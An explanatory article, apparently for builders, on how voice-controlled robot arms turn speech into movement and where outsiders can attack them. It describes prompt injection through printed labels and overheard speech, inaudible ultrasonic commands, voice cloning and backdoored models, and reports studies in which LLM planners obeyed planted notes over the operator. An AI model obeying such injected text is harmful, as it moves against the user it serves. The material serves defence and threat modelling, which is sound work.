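# How voice-controlled robot arms work and where they can be attacked

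## How a spoken command becomes an arm movement

A voice-controlled robot arm is a jointed mechanical arm that carries out spoken requests. Researchers build these arms for people with limited use of their hands, who would otherwise steer a wheelchair-mounted arm with a joystick, one axis and one mode at a time. Companies also publish instructions for tabletop versions that students and developers can assemble. Earlier voice control mostly matched fixed words to fixed motions. Newer systems pass the request through a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, so users can phrase the request as they like.

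A spoken request passes through speech recognition, a language model, a camera system and a motion controller, and the data changes form at each hand-over. A builder can inspect the system at these points, and someone other than the user can insert data there.

The example throughout is a table-top arm with six joints and a gripper. A depth camera, which records a colour and a distance for every pixel, is fixed above the table. A red cup and a tray are within the arm's reach, and the user says, "Put the red cup on the tray."

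### From sound to motor commands

The system stays idle until a small detector picks out the wake phrase, a fixed phrase that switches on everything else. In Seeed Studio's *Add Voice Interaction to Your SO-ARM10x with reSpeaker Flex*, a set of instructions for a low-cost kit, the phrase is "Hey Jarvis" and the program then records for three seconds. At 16,000 measurements a second, a common rate for speech, the recording contains 48,000 numbers. Each number is the air pressure at the microphone at one moment, so the recording includes everything audible in the room.

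The speech recogniser, the model that turns recorded sound into text, converts those numbers into seven words. The samples also contained the pitch of the voice and some information about how far away it was, and several microphones would have given its direction. None of this is in the words, so a later stage cannot tell from the text who spoke.

A language model called the planner then turns the request into a sequence of robot actions. It receives the sentence, standing instructions from the builder and usually a description of what is on the table. It outputs a function call, a structured message that names one permitted action and its arguments. Here the call might be `place(object="red cup", destination="tray")`.

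This is the first point at which the system chooses an interpretation of the command. Sikorski, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Robotic Arms through Natural Language Processing, Computer Vision, and Edge Computing*, drove a four-joint arm with a chain of this kind. They gave their planner commands such as a request to pretend it was "opposite day" and move right, for which the correct output is a move to the left. A word-for-word translation would get this wrong, which is why a planner is useful. But a planner is also hard to check, because its output can differ from what the user said and still be right.

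The planner may receive either a list of the objects on the table or the camera image itself. If it receives the image, its input also includes any writing in view.

The command doesn't give the cup's position, so a vision program has to find it. The program takes the phrase "red cup" and the current picture and returns an image region, which consists of the cup's pixels and their distances from the camera. Intel's *LLM Robotics Demo*, a published recipe for a six-axis arm, uses one model to outline the things in the picture and another to match outlines to words. In an invented example, the middle of the region lies at column 406 and row 197 of the picture and 0.70 metres below the camera. The program uses the camera's optics and its place relative to the arm to convert this to a point in the robot's coordinates, which puts the rim of the cup 35 centimetres in front of the arm's base, 10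 centimetres to the right and 10 centimetres above the table. Sikorski and colleagues used a printed square marker on the arm to work out where the camera was relative to the base. The program locates the tray in the same way, which gives it a second point.

One function call expands into several targets for the gripper: above the cup, down to it, up again with the gripper closed, across to the tray, and down to the tray, where the gripper opens. Inverse kinematics calculates the six joint angles that bring the gripper to the position and orientation of each target. The controller, which is the software and electronics that drive the joints within set limits, splits the planned path into small steps and sends the motors a command for each. In *Pixel*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) refresh the joint targets of a wheeled humanoid robot 200 times a second.

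The steps that convert a point to robot coordinates and then to joint angles do not depend on language. *Vision-Based Hand Shadowing for Robotic Manipulation via Inverse Kinematics* (2026) describes a low-cost arm that follows a person's hand by applying the same steps to points from a depth camera. Grasps succeeded in 86.7% of trials in an orderly table-top test and in 9.3% in a grocery store and a pharmacy, where surrounding objects hid the hand. The calculation was the same in both settings, but even a correct calculation sends the gripper to the wrong spot if the camera supplies a bad point.

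### Three designs and what a builder can inspect in each

The full chain just described makes errors easier to trace because an assessor can check the output of each stage. If the arm lifts an orange mug instead of the red cup, the assessor can read the sentence, then the function call, then look at the region the vision program marked. The first wrong item points to the stage at fault. Sikorski and colleagues' arm and Intel's recipe both follow this pattern, except that Intel's planner writes program code instead of returning a function call.

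Seeed Studio's kit uses a simpler version, in which the planner returns the name of a pose that the builder recorded earlier and the kit reads the joint values from a file. The kit has no camera, so nobody can mislead it with a printed label, but it can grasp the cup only if the cup is where it was when the builder recorded the pose.

Another design uses an audio-native model as the planner, a language model that takes sound directly, without a separate transcript in between. Xiao and Cossovich (2026), in *VoiceGuard*, chose this design for a wheelchair-mounted arm because it avoids a speech recogniser's errors on short commands. However, nobody can read what the planner acted on. Developers can still request a transcript, but OpenAI warns them in *Server events*, a reference page for programmers, to treat it as guidance "rather than precisely what the model heard". Elsewhere in its documentation,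 OpenAI explains that a separate speech recognition model produces the transcript and that its text may differ from the planner's interpretation.

A log that pairs the sentence "Put the red cup on the tray" with a function call for the kettle would therefore be weak evidence of what went wrong. Xiao and Cossovich have their planner include a transcript in its output, which helps an auditor, but the model also generates that text, so it isn't a record of what the model received. Only the recording shows that, and an assessor who wants to rely on it has to store audio from somebody's home. The design also has no step where a filter could screen sentences before they reach the planner.

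The remaining design changes the other end of the chain by using a vision-language-action model, a single model that maps camera images and an instruction directly to arm movements. Builders train it on demonstrations in which a person steers the arm, 50 for each task in Xiao and Cossovich's prototype. The model replaces the vision program and the coordinate step, and often inverse kinematics as well, so the log no longer includes the image region or the cup's position. If the gripper heads for the wrong cup, the log shows the images and the movements but not which object the model had picked out.

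Some checks still work, such as limits on speed, step size or reach, because they need only the movements. Tao and colleagues' model outputs target positions for the grippers, which a controller converts into joint motion. A program could therefore check whether the next target lies outside a permitted zone, but not whether the target is the cup.

In both systems, the planner chooses from a list of trained tasks, and the vision-language-action model receives a fixed instruction for the chosen task instead of the user's own words. Connecting a speech recogniser directly to such a model removes both that protection and the function call. Xiao and Cossovich's arm combines an audio-native planner with a vision-language-action model, which leaves the sound, the function call and the movements to inspect. They do most of their checking on the function call, running five tests on it before the arm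 moves.

### Who can write to each hand-over

A trust boundary is a point where data from a source the builder does not control enters a part that acts on it. Five kinds of outsider matter for this arm, and they differ mainly in the access they need.

Anyone in the room can speak and move objects, including people who mean no harm. Xiao and Cossovich point out that speech from caregivers reaches the microphone as easily as the user's. A hidden loudspeaker, a television or a phone on the shelf can also play speech at any hour with nobody present. Someone who places a printed label needs only a minute at the table and can leave long before the user gives the command.

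An attack from a program on the robot's network needs no access to the room. Many arms, including those of Sikorski and colleagues and of Intel, run on ROS 2, widely used robot software in which programs exchange messages on named channels called topics. *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) lists the known weaknesses of ROS, the predecessor of ROS 2: programs can join without proving who they are, inject messages into topics and impersonate one another.

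The model supplier has the earliest chance to tamper with the system, before the arm is set up. The US standards institute NIST (2025) lists suppliers of model technology among those who could add malicious code to a model. Few builders train every model themselves. Intel's recipe uses separate speech, language and vision models that the reader downloads from outside sources. Seeed Studio's kit sends both the recording and the sentence to a cloud service, whose operator could then alter either.

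| Hand-over | What passes for the cup | Who can write to it directly | Design that removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room to microphone | Sound | A person in the room; a hidden loudspeaker | None |
| Microphone to speech recogniser | 48,000 sound samples | A program on the network, if the recogniser runs on another machine | None; an audio-native model receives the samples instead |
| Speech recogniser to planner | "Put the red cup on the tray" | The recogniser's supplier; a program on the network | Audio-native planner |
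| Camera to planner | A picture, or words read from it | Someone who places a printed label; a person in the room; a program on the network | Any planner that receives no picture and no text from one |
| Planner to robot program | A function call with "red cup" and "tray" | The planner's supplier; a program on the network | Speech recogniser wired straight to a vision-language-action model |
| Vision program to coordinate step | An image region with depth | The vision model's supplier; a program on the network | Vision-language-action model |
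| Coordinate step to inverse kinematics | A point 35 cm ahead and 10 cm to the right | A program on the network; a person who moves the camera | Vision-language-action model |
| Inverse kinematics to controller | Six joint angles per target | A program on the network | Some vision-language-action models, whose supplier can then shape the movements |
| Controller to motors | A stream of motor commands | A program with control of the robot's computer | None |

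The table lists direct access, but an attacker can influence much more indirectly. An attacker with a loudspeaker cannot write joint angles, but can play a sentence that leads to a function call, which then produces joint angles. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, bases its whole classification on this kind of cascade, in which a misread object leads to flawed reasoning, then to an unsafe plan, then to a dangerous action. The indirect route is harder for the attacker because every stage must turn the input into something that serves the attack. A hostile program that publishes joint angles on a topic skips those stages, so no test of the sentence or the function call will catch it.

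### What an attacker may want

An attacker may want to make the arm move incorrectly, keep it from moving, or take control of the robot's computer. These goals require different amounts of effort, and a defence against one may not prevent the others.

A wrong movement caused by an attacker is what NIST calls an integrity violation, meaning that the system produces outputs that match the attacker's objective. For example, the arm might drop the cup on the floor or reach for a knife. Getting a particular wrong movement is not easy. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, observe that attackers usually have to tune malicious text until the planner's output becomes a command the robot can execute. Their simulated kitchen experiments include a category for runs in which the robot completes both the user's task and the attacker's. On the example arm, the cup would arrive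 on the tray as asked, but the arm would have pushed a glass off the table on the way. A builder could easily overlook such a run, because a log that records only whether the cup arrived would count it as a success.

Preventing the arm from moving, which NIST calls an availability breakdown, is much easier for an attacker than causing a wrong movement. The attacker can drown out the command with noise, put a cloth over the camera, or flood the network with messages. A clumsy attempt to cause a wrong movement can also leave the arm motionless, and Nagaraja and colleagues class a run as denial of service when the attacker's task and the user's both fail. This can be harmful, for example when someone depends on the arm to drink. Safety features can make such attacks slightly easier. An arm that halts whenever its microphone picks up the word "stop" will also halt when a prankster says it, though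 the added safety probably justifies that risk.

An attacker who controls the robot's computer keeps that control after a command ends, and can send motor commands directly, switch off software limits, and use the camera and microphone to monitor the household. The obvious way in is through the network, but an attacker may also get in through the planner. Vassilev, in a NIST slide presentation, warns that attackers can hijack agents, meaning language models that act through software tools, to execute arbitrary code and steal data. If the planner can only return function calls from a fixed list, a hijacked planner can do no more harm than the worst call on that list. If it writes code, as in Intel's recipe, the harm is limited only by what the robot's computer permits that code to do.

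### Why text is the critical hand-over

Suppose the user says, "Put the red cup on the tray." A caregiver across the room tells a visitor, "Leave the cup where it is," and a card on the tray has a few words printed on it. The speech recogniser turns both remarks into text. The camera captures the card, and its words are read either by text-reading software or by the planner itself, if it can process images. All three can reach the planner as the same kind of input, and nothing in the words identifies whose instructions the arm should follow.

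The builder can label each piece of text with its origin, which helps, but the labels don't guarantee that the model will treat the text accordingly. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, the text they receive. They only predict the next token, or fragment of text. In SQL injection, an older attack, a visitor to a website types database commands into a form. Programmers can prevent this with queries that keep data and commands strictly separate. Language models have no equivalent safeguard, and he thinks it quite possible that they never will.

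Prompt injection is text or speech from an outsider that the language model treats as an instruction. On this arm, a card beside the cup causes the planner to output the edge of the table, instead of the tray, as the destination.

Sources do not always draw the line between direct and indirect injection in the same place. NIST calls an injection direct when it comes from the system's primary user and indirect when it arrives through an outside resource that the attacker controls. Nagaraja and colleagues call it direct when an attacker alters the task instruction itself, for instance in a compromised task queue, and indirect when the text is in the robot's surroundings and enters as an observation. A stranger's voice fits NIST's scheme badly because it arrives through the user's own channel but does not come from the user. Assessors who use either set of definitions would need to add overheard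 speech separately.

When Samarakoon and colleagues put printed notes under an overhead depth camera, the notes redirected three planners in 27.0%, 29.4% and 5.0% of trials. The team used still photographs and moved no arm, and stronger models have since appeared, so these rates are a poor guide to systems on sale today. Another finding may hold for longer. In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model mentioned the note when explaining its plan. The models had read the notes correctly but ranked them above the operator's command, a failure that *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) calls trust boundary confusion.

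Reading text more accurately would not solve that problem. Samarakoon and colleagues stopped every attack in their tests by masking all text in the picture before it reached the planner, but they caution that this may disrupt tasks that require the robot to read a label. If the user asks for the cup to go on the tray marked "kitchen", the planner needs to see that word.

Two other kinds of attack do not depend on the meaning of words. An adversarial example is an input with calculated changes that make a model misread it but that people barely notice, if at all. For example, a faint pattern on a blue cup could make this arm's vision program mark it as the red one. A backdoor is behaviour hidden in a model during training that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A downloaded vision model with a backdoor could find red cups correctly until a certain sticker lies on the table, and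 then mark the user's hand instead.

Computed changes to a sound can make a speech recogniser output a sentence that nobody in the room heard, and a recogniser with a backdoor can do the same when it receives its trigger. In both cases, the planner receives the text as an ordinary request, with no evidence of where the words came from. The direction of the voice, its pitch, and any sign that it came from a loudspeaker exist only in the sound, so a builder who wants to use them has to do so before the speech recogniser finishes its work.

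## Choosing the microphone and deciding whose voice counts

The builder can first use the direction, pitch and loudness of a voice when choosing the microphone. For the example arm, the usual choices are a headset and a microphone array near the table. Either can have a push-to-talk button.

### Headset, array or button

A headset makes the user's voice easier to separate from other sounds because its microphone is close to the user's mouth. In open air, the amplitude of a sound halves each time the distance from its source doubles. If the microphone is 3 centimetres from the user's mouth, the user's voice reaches it with 100 times the amplitude of an equally loud television 3 metres away, a difference of 40 decibels. With a table microphone 60 centimetres from the user, the difference falls to a factor of five, or 14 decibels. Echoes reduce both differences, but a system with a headset can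 still use a loudness threshold that the user's voice passes and a visitor's conversation does not.

That threshold stops overheard speech and a phone playing at normal volume on a shelf, but not a much louder loudspeaker or one hidden close to the user's head. The people who most need the arm, such as those who cannot lift a cup, may also need a caregiver to put the headset on and charge it. A throat microphone, which picks up vibrations through the skin, is harder to reach with outside sound. Ning, Wang and Tang (2025), in *MetaGuardian*, describe earlier work that used one to tell the user's voice from an external loudspeaker, but they doubt that such extra hardware is practical for most devices.

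A microphone array has several microphones a few centimetres apart and compares when a sound reaches each one. Sound takes about 0.17 milliseconds to travel 6 centimetres, which is just under three samples at 16,000 samples a second. Software can use these delays to estimate the direction of a voice, amplify speech from the user's chair and suppress sound from elsewhere. This weakens the sound of a television on the opposite wall or a person in the doorway, but not that of a caregiver leaning over the user's shoulder or a loudspeaker behind the chair, because both are in the direction being amplified. The user doesn't have to wear a microphone but has to stay in the area the software is set to amplify, which is awkward in a wheelchair.

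With push-to-talk, the system ignores all sound until the user presses a switch. A command played at night from a hidden loudspeaker therefore has no effect, a protection that neither a headset nor a microphone array can guarantee. But the switch lets in every voice while the user holds it down. A switch that disconnects the microphone is safer than one that only signals a program to start listening, because a hostile program on the robot's computer can ignore that signal. Users who cannot press a button need a switch they can operate with their head or breath, and a command to halt has to work without the switch.

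### The wake phrase and the end of the command

A wake phrase lets the user give a command without pressing a button, but it does little to keep other people from doing the same. Everyone in the house knows the phrase, and Seeed Studio publishes the one for its kit. *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), a study of attacks on voice assistants, notes that Amazon's Echo accepted its wake word from anyone, while Apple's Siri accepted "Hey Siri" only from the person who had trained it. A wake phrase that works for anyone mainly prevents accidents, such as the arm obeying an actor on television who tells someone to put a cup down.

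An assistant that checks who says the wake phrase may still accept commands from anyone. Zhang and colleagues explain that, after activation, assistants typically switched to speech recognition that accepted any voice. A visitor could therefore give the command after the user said the wake phrase. A builder who wants to check the speaker has to check the whole recording, including the command.

The wake phrase is also the easiest part for an attacker to deliver, because it is short. When Zhang and colleagues attacked a smartwatch in simulated street noise, their hidden wake phrase worked in 90% of attempts and a longer hidden command in 30%. Users have to say the phrase before every request, and people with weak or slurred speech may have to repeat it.

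The system also needs a rule for when to stop recording. Seeed Studio's kit always records for three seconds. "Put the red cup on the tray" takes about two, so another person's words can be recorded in the remaining second. A speech detector, a program that labels each short stretch of sound as speech or silence, can instead end the recording after a set pause. A half-second pause keeps out most later sound but cuts off a user who stops for breath. A two-second pause suits a slow speaker but picks up more of the other sounds in the room.

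A speech detector doesn't distinguish one voice from another, so it doesn't exclude other people who talk before the pause that ends the recording. An attacker can also delay the arm by leaving a radio on to keep the recording going. A maximum recording length limits that delay.

### Commands nobody in the room can hear

A hidden loudspeaker does not have to make an audible sound. In an ideal microphone, the electrical output would be exactly proportional to the sound pressure. Sounds too high for people to hear would stay too high, and a filter would remove them. Real microphones and their amplifiers have a small additional response that depends on the square of the input:

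output = A × input + B × input²

A is the ordinary sensitivity, and B sets the size of the squared term. Squaring creates new frequencies, including the difference between any two frequencies in the input. Two inaudible tones 300 Hz apart therefore produce a faint 300 Hz tone, which is within the range of speech.

An attacker uses this by varying the strength of an ultrasonic tone to match the waveform of a spoken command. The squared term turns that pattern back into speech inside the microphone circuit. The filter comes afterwards, so it removes the ultrasound but keeps the command. The speech recogniser then receives a command that nobody in the room heard.

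Zhang and colleagues named this attack DolphinAttack and tried it on 16 devices with seven speech recognition systems. It worked on nearly all of them, at maximum distances from 2 centimetres to 1.75 metres. In *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), Song and Mittal reported an attack that succeeded in every attempt on an Android phone at 3 metres and in 80% of attempts on an Amazon Echo at 2 metres. The overview *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) credits DolphinAttack as the first and describes Song and Mittal's Princeton experiments as parallel work. It also reports a later attack from 7.6 metres with a group of loudspeakers.

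The attacker needs equipment near the arm and benefits from knowing which microphone it uses. Zhang and colleagues found that the attack's success depended far more on the audio hardware than on the speech recognition software. Results were similar on two identical phones but varied widely across different models running the same assistant. The iPhone 6 Plus resisted the attack well, so the weakness is not inevitable.

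Some newer devices are still vulnerable to inaudible commands. In *SUAD*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sent such commands through a table top from a small transmitter fixed underneath. They tested six phones, including Samsung's Galaxy S24, and activated the voice assistants with median success rates above 89.8%. Objects that blocked sound in the air above the table made little difference. A table-top robot arm could be exposed to the same attack if its microphone stands on the table. Mounting the microphone on a wall or stand would remove the direct path, but the researchers did not test this, and the vibrating table also sends some ultrasound into the air.

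Many microphones filter out ultrasound, but often too late to block hidden speech. In *Sirens' Whisper*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined recordings from three devices. Hidden speech got through on all three, even though two of the devices, an iPhone 14 Pro and a commercial microphone, removed the high frequencies. The filtering even helped the attacker, because it erased the leftover ultrasound matching the speech, which some detectors look for.

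A builder who buys a bare microphone can check its data sheet. Infineon's *IM67D128BV01 Datasheet* (2025) includes a graph of the microphone's sensitivity up to 80,000 vibrations a second, about four times the limit of human hearing. The graph compares this with the microphone's sensitivity to an ordinary audible tone, on a scale from 10 decibels below to 30 decibels above, which is an odd range for a part designed to suppress ultrasound strongly. Such a graph shows how much ultrasound gets in but not the size of the squared term, so only a test with the finished device can show whether a hidden command gets through.

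The surest way to stop ultrasound is to block it before it reaches the microphone. Ning and colleagues explain that a filter ahead of the amplifier would help, but manufacturers usually seal the microphone and amplifier inside one chip. They instead propose a 3D-printed resin cover with small cavities that absorb ultrasound before it enters. In controlled tests on nine devices, the cover blocked three inaudible attacks every time within the distances at which they normally work. It needs no power, and because the resin is opaque, it also blocks laser beams, which other researchers have used to inject commands from more than 100 metres away. It would not stop a headset cable from picking up a command as radio interference, an attack that Zhang and colleagues mention from earlier work.

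Liu, Zhu and colleagues propose an active defence: a loudspeaker beside the microphone continuously plays an inaudible signal that garbles hidden commands. In tests against three attacks, it blocked more than 98% of attempts and left normal speech usable. For a home-built arm, the cover looks simpler because nothing has to keep running. A microphone array may add a second check, because ultrasound reaches its microphones with a different timing pattern from a voice. However, Ning and colleagues warn that detectors based on signal features transfer poorly from one device to another.

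None of these experiments involved a robot arm. An arm that moves when nobody has spoken would probably alarm anyone watching, whereas a phone can send a message unnoticed. An attacker could avoid suspicion by waiting until the user gives a command.

### Instructions injected while the user is speaking

Liu, Li and colleagues tested this kind of timing in *Piggybacking on Perception* (July 2026). They mixed users' commands with malicious ones to make 2,160 audio samples, and played them to 11 agents built on language models that accept sound. The samples covered eight everyday scenarios, such as banking and smart-home control, and ten ways of disguising the malicious command. Some disguises made the command inaudible, some made it resemble background noise, and others left it audible but hard to follow, for example by using a foreign language.

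The attacks succeeded 49.37% of the time on average across the 11 models, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average rate, at 69.10%. The attack method mattered at least as much as the model. DolphinAttack samples succeeded in 81.55% of cases on average, and whispered ones in 5.77%. The attacks also interfered with the user's own commands. Gemini 3 Pro carried out 93% of these without an attack and 41% with one.

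A low attack success rate did not necessarily mean a model was secure. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 26.95%, but it completed only 42% of ordinary commands with no attacker present. Liu, Li and colleagues suggest that models that are better at understanding audio may also pick up more of the hidden instructions. Eleven models are too few to establish a rule, but builders can't count on a more capable planner to solve the problem by itself.

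The agents were software, not robots, and ran in a sandbox, an isolated test environment with more than 50 simulated tools. Another language model helped judge from the logs whether an agent had followed the attacker's instructions. The researchers caution that a logged tool call doesn't prove that a real product would have carried out the action.

The 69.10% figure would carry over to the example arm only if the second voice remained effective after crossing the room. In a physical test at half a metre, the mean attack success rate fell from 69% with the loudspeaker directly in front of the device to 28% with it at a right angle. A headset should lower the success rate further, although the study did not test one. On a commercial smartphone, with 20 volunteers giving the genuine commands, inaudible attacks succeeded in roughly 60% of trials, so the effect is not limited to audio files.

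For the attack to work, the arm's planner would also have to receive both voices. An audio-native planner, like the models in the study, does. If a separate speech recogniser transcribes the audio first, the attacker's words must appear in the transcript, and the recogniser might drop the quieter voice or merge the two into nonsense.

Then the planner's available function calls would have to include a harmful one. The simulated tools included bank settings and file uploads, while the example arm may have only a handful of movements, but an attacker could still change the destination from the tray to the edge of the table. Finally, the call would have to pass any checks before the arm moves, and the user would have to miss the mistake or react too late. A user who has just asked for the cup expects the arm to reach for it, so the first seconds of the wrong movement could look normal.

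### Checking for a second voice

Liu, Li and colleagues also built a defence that checks whether one person gave the whole command. A program first splits the recording into a main voice and a remainder. If the remainder is loud enough to matter, a second program compares the two voices, using a threshold that depends on their relative loudness. A speech recogniser then transcribes the remainder. The system blocks the command only if the remainder is loud enough, comes from a different voice and contains meaningful speech rather than laughter or a stray word.

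The defence detected up to 96% of attacks, depending on the method. Its effect on the agents' actions varied more. The average attack success rate fell from 70.55% to 2.32% for one inaudible method, but only from 81.55% to 33.95% for DolphinAttack. For instructions in a foreign language, the rate fell to 29.00%.

To measure false alarms, the researchers added background recordings to harmless commands and counted how many the system blocked. It blocked 1.5% or less with recordings from a park, a bus, street traffic and a station, but 14% with those from a cafeteria and 35% with those from a meeting where several people talked at once. At 35%, a person who gives 20 commands over a family meal would have about seven blocked. The researchers suggest asking the user to confirm a doubtful command, which is safer than guessing but tedious for the user.

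The check does not need a recording of the user in advance, so it cannot identify the user. A visitor who speaks alone passes because there is only one voice.

### Checking for the right voice

Speaker verification checks whether a command comes from an authorised user. The user records some speech during set-up, and a model turns it into a voiceprint, a list of numbers that describes the voice. The model does the same with each new command and measures how similar the two lists are. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the system accepts the speaker.

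Speaker verification works well against ordinary visitors. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) tested a leading model that wrongly accepted other people's real voices only 0.01% of the time. The user and any caregiver allowed to operate the arm must enrol their voices, and the system will sometimes reject them, for example when a cold or fatigue changes how they sound.

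Voice cloning, which uses software to generate speech in a particular person's voice, undermines that protection. All three cloning systems in the same study got past the verification model at high rates. Their imitations had an average similarity above 0.55, close to the 0.6 to 0.8 typical for two recordings of the same person. According to the study, 10 to 30 minutes of someone's speech is enough to defeat such systems, but other researchers needed far less. *When Fine-Tuning is Not Enough* (2025) describes clones made from different amounts of speech, including a single sentence, and all of them scored above 0.70 with another verification model. Liu, Zhu and colleagues used about five seconds of the victim's speech for their attack through the table.

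Scores from different models are not directly comparable, and a high score does not mean that an attack on a particular product will succeed. Still, the attacker no longer needs much skill. *De-AntiFake* (2025) points out that online services and freely available models can imitate voices that were not in their training data. Someone who has visited the user, or has a voicemail from them, may already have enough audio to imitate them. An attacker who has recorded the user giving a suitable command can just play it back.

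Based on how each check works, they would treat the same sounds differently:

| Sound at the microphone | Speaker verification | One-speaker check |
|---|---|---|
| A visitor gives a command alone | Usually rejects it | Accepts it |
| A visitor or loudspeaker talks over the user | May accept it if the user's voice dominates | Often blocks it |
| A clone of the user gives a command alone | Often accepts it | Accepts it |
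| A clone talks over the user | Often accepts it | Less reliable, because the voices match |
| The user speaks alone with a hoarse voice | May reject it | Accepts it |
| The user speaks while the family chats | May reject it | Often raises a false alarm |

Liu, Li and colleagues decided against speaker verification because many devices serve passing users who never enrol, and because fake voices can defeat it. The first reason matters little for an arm with one regular user, but the second applies fully.

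Some verification systems therefore add a detector for synthetic speech. An audio-native planner is probably not a reliable substitute for these systems unless it has been trained for the task. In *Large Audio Language Models for Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification*, Savelyeva, Perunova and colleagues (2026) found that, without special training, such models did little better than chance at judging whether a voice was genuine and belonged to the user. Training closed the gap with conventional systems, but a builder who rents a general-purpose model from a cloud service may not be able to train it.

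Speaker verification is still worth having on the example arm, because visitors and televisions are far more common than attackers with a cloned voice, but it should not be the only check that authorises a risky movement. A cloned voice also has to reach the microphone at the right moment, so a headset with a push-to-talk switch makes even a perfect clone harder to use.

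## Turning speech into text

A recording that passes these checks goes to the speech recogniser. Many builders use Whisper, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2022 and that anyone can run on their own computer. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) puts downloads of one version, whisper-large-v3, at roughly 4.6 million a month, about eight times those of its nearest open rival. Some newer models make fewer errors in the languages they cover, but Whisper covers 99 languages and its licence allows commercial use.

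### How Whisper works

The program first turns the sound into a spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy at each frequency over time. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes the original version of Whisper, which measures the energy in 80 frequency bands over a window of 25 milliseconds, or 400 samples, then moves the window forward 10 milliseconds and repeats. The two seconds of "Put the red cup on the tray" become about 200 columns of 80 numbers. Whisper works on 30 seconds at a time, so it pads shorter recordings with silence.

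The encoder, the first half of the model, converts the chart into 1,500 lists of numbers, each describing a short stretch of sound in the context of the whole recording. The decoder, the second half, then writes the text one token at a time. For each position it calculates a probability for every token it knows. *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) gives the formula, which in words is:

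probability of the next token = P(token | tokens so far, sound, prompt)

The prompt contains markers for things such as the language and whether to transcribe or translate. The probability depends on both the sound and the text so far.

Suppose the user slurs the word "red", and after "Put the" the decoder gives "bread" a probability of 0.5 and "red" a probability of 0.4. If the decoder always chose the most likely token, it would write "bread". Radford and colleagues instead keep the five best candidate sentences and compare their total probabilities. If "cup" has a probability of 0.9 after "red" but only 0.3 after "bread", "red cup" has a total probability of 0.36 and "bread cup" 0.15, so the decoder chooses "red cup".

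In this case, the decoder uses patterns in ordinary language to correct a fault in the sound. These patterns can also introduce an error. If the user asks for the cup to go *under* the tray and that word is unclear, the decoder may well write "on", because people say that more often.

### Text that nobody spoke

If the sound is faint or contains no speech, the decoder relies mostly on which texts are common, and it may still produce a fluent sentence. Radford and colleagues saw this early on, when their models produced plausible but almost always wrong names for the speakers. They also reported transcripts unrelated to the recording.

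Zolkepli tested whisper-large-v3 on 42 clips of room noise, and it wrote words for 26 of them. It also wrote words for almost all of 4,421 real recordings in which a speech detector had found no voice. The invented text is often a stock phrase such as "thank you for watching". In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three other speech recognisers wrote text for 25% to 29% of recordings that contained only noise.

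A stock phrase should do no harm on the example arm, because it matches none of the planner's function calls. A half-audible command is more worrying, because the decoder may fill the gap with a plausible object or destination. Zolkepli describes a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues that used more than 13,000 clips of speech from people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained entire invented phrases or sentences, and the rate was higher for speakers with longer pauses. This matters for an assistive arm because a stroke can affect both speech and the use of a hand.

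Retraining can make the model less likely to write words when nobody is speaking, but it may also make the model miss real speech. One Whisper version, trained partly on recordings without speech, wrote words for only 16.7% of the room-noise clips. However, it recovered only 41.1% of the phrases spoken by a synthetic voice, compared with 69.8% for whisper-large-v3. Zolkepli's own best version wrote words for 2.4% of the room-noise clips and recovered 82.7% of the phrases, but it still wrote words for 47.8% of the real recordings without a voice. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports that adjusting the model's internal signals while it ran cut whisper-large-v3's hallucination rate on the study's non-speech recordings from 86.88% to 27.33%. A builder should therefore keep a speech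 detector in front of any version of the recogniser.

### Word error rate does not measure danger

Developers usually compare speech recognisers by word error rate. They line up the transcript with the words spoken and count substitutions (wrong words), deletions (missing words) and insertions (extra words).

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

The rate treats every mistake as equally serious, which is a poor fit for a machine that acts on the text:

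| Words spoken | Transcript | Mistakes | Word error rate | Effect on the arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the red cup on the tray | Put the bread cup on the tray | 1 substitution | 1/7, or 14% | May reach for the bread |
| Don't lift the cup | Lift the cup | 1 deletion | 1/4, or 25% | Does what the user forbade |
| Put the red cup on the tray | Um, put that red cup onto that tray | 3 substitutions, 1 insertion | 4/7, or 57% | None |

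The transcript with the highest error rate is the only harmless one. Whisper could realistically drop the "don't", because Radford and colleagues list missing words at the start or end of a segment among its known faults.

Researchers have found the same mismatch in other settings. *SITAR* (2026) compares two sentences about booking a flight, each transcribed without the word "not". Both have a word error rate of 5.26%, but in one the missing word reverses the traveller's reason for choosing the flight, and in the other it reverses the choice itself.

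An average over many recordings hides even more. Zolkepli measured a word error rate of 60.7% for one Whisper version on Malaysian speech, but this fell to 33.9% without the roughly 1% of clips in which the model got stuck repeating itself. *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (Sangchai, Boonpun and colleagues, 2025) reports a mean recognition accuracy of 97.9% for a voice-controlled arm with three speakers. The scores appear to count words. Two of the speakers scored 14 out of 15 on a request to hand over a small screw on the right, but this doesn't show whether the system missed "the" or "right".

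A builder needs a count of mistakes that would change what the arm does. *Beyond WER* (2026) defines a similar measure for medicine, the negation error rate, which is the share of conversations in which the transcript adds or drops a negation, for example by turning "no fever" into "fever". *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) measures the share of sentences that lose their intended meaning. For the example arm, an assessor could count transcripts with the wrong action, object or destination, and count lost negations separately.

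### Sound designed to mislead the recogniser

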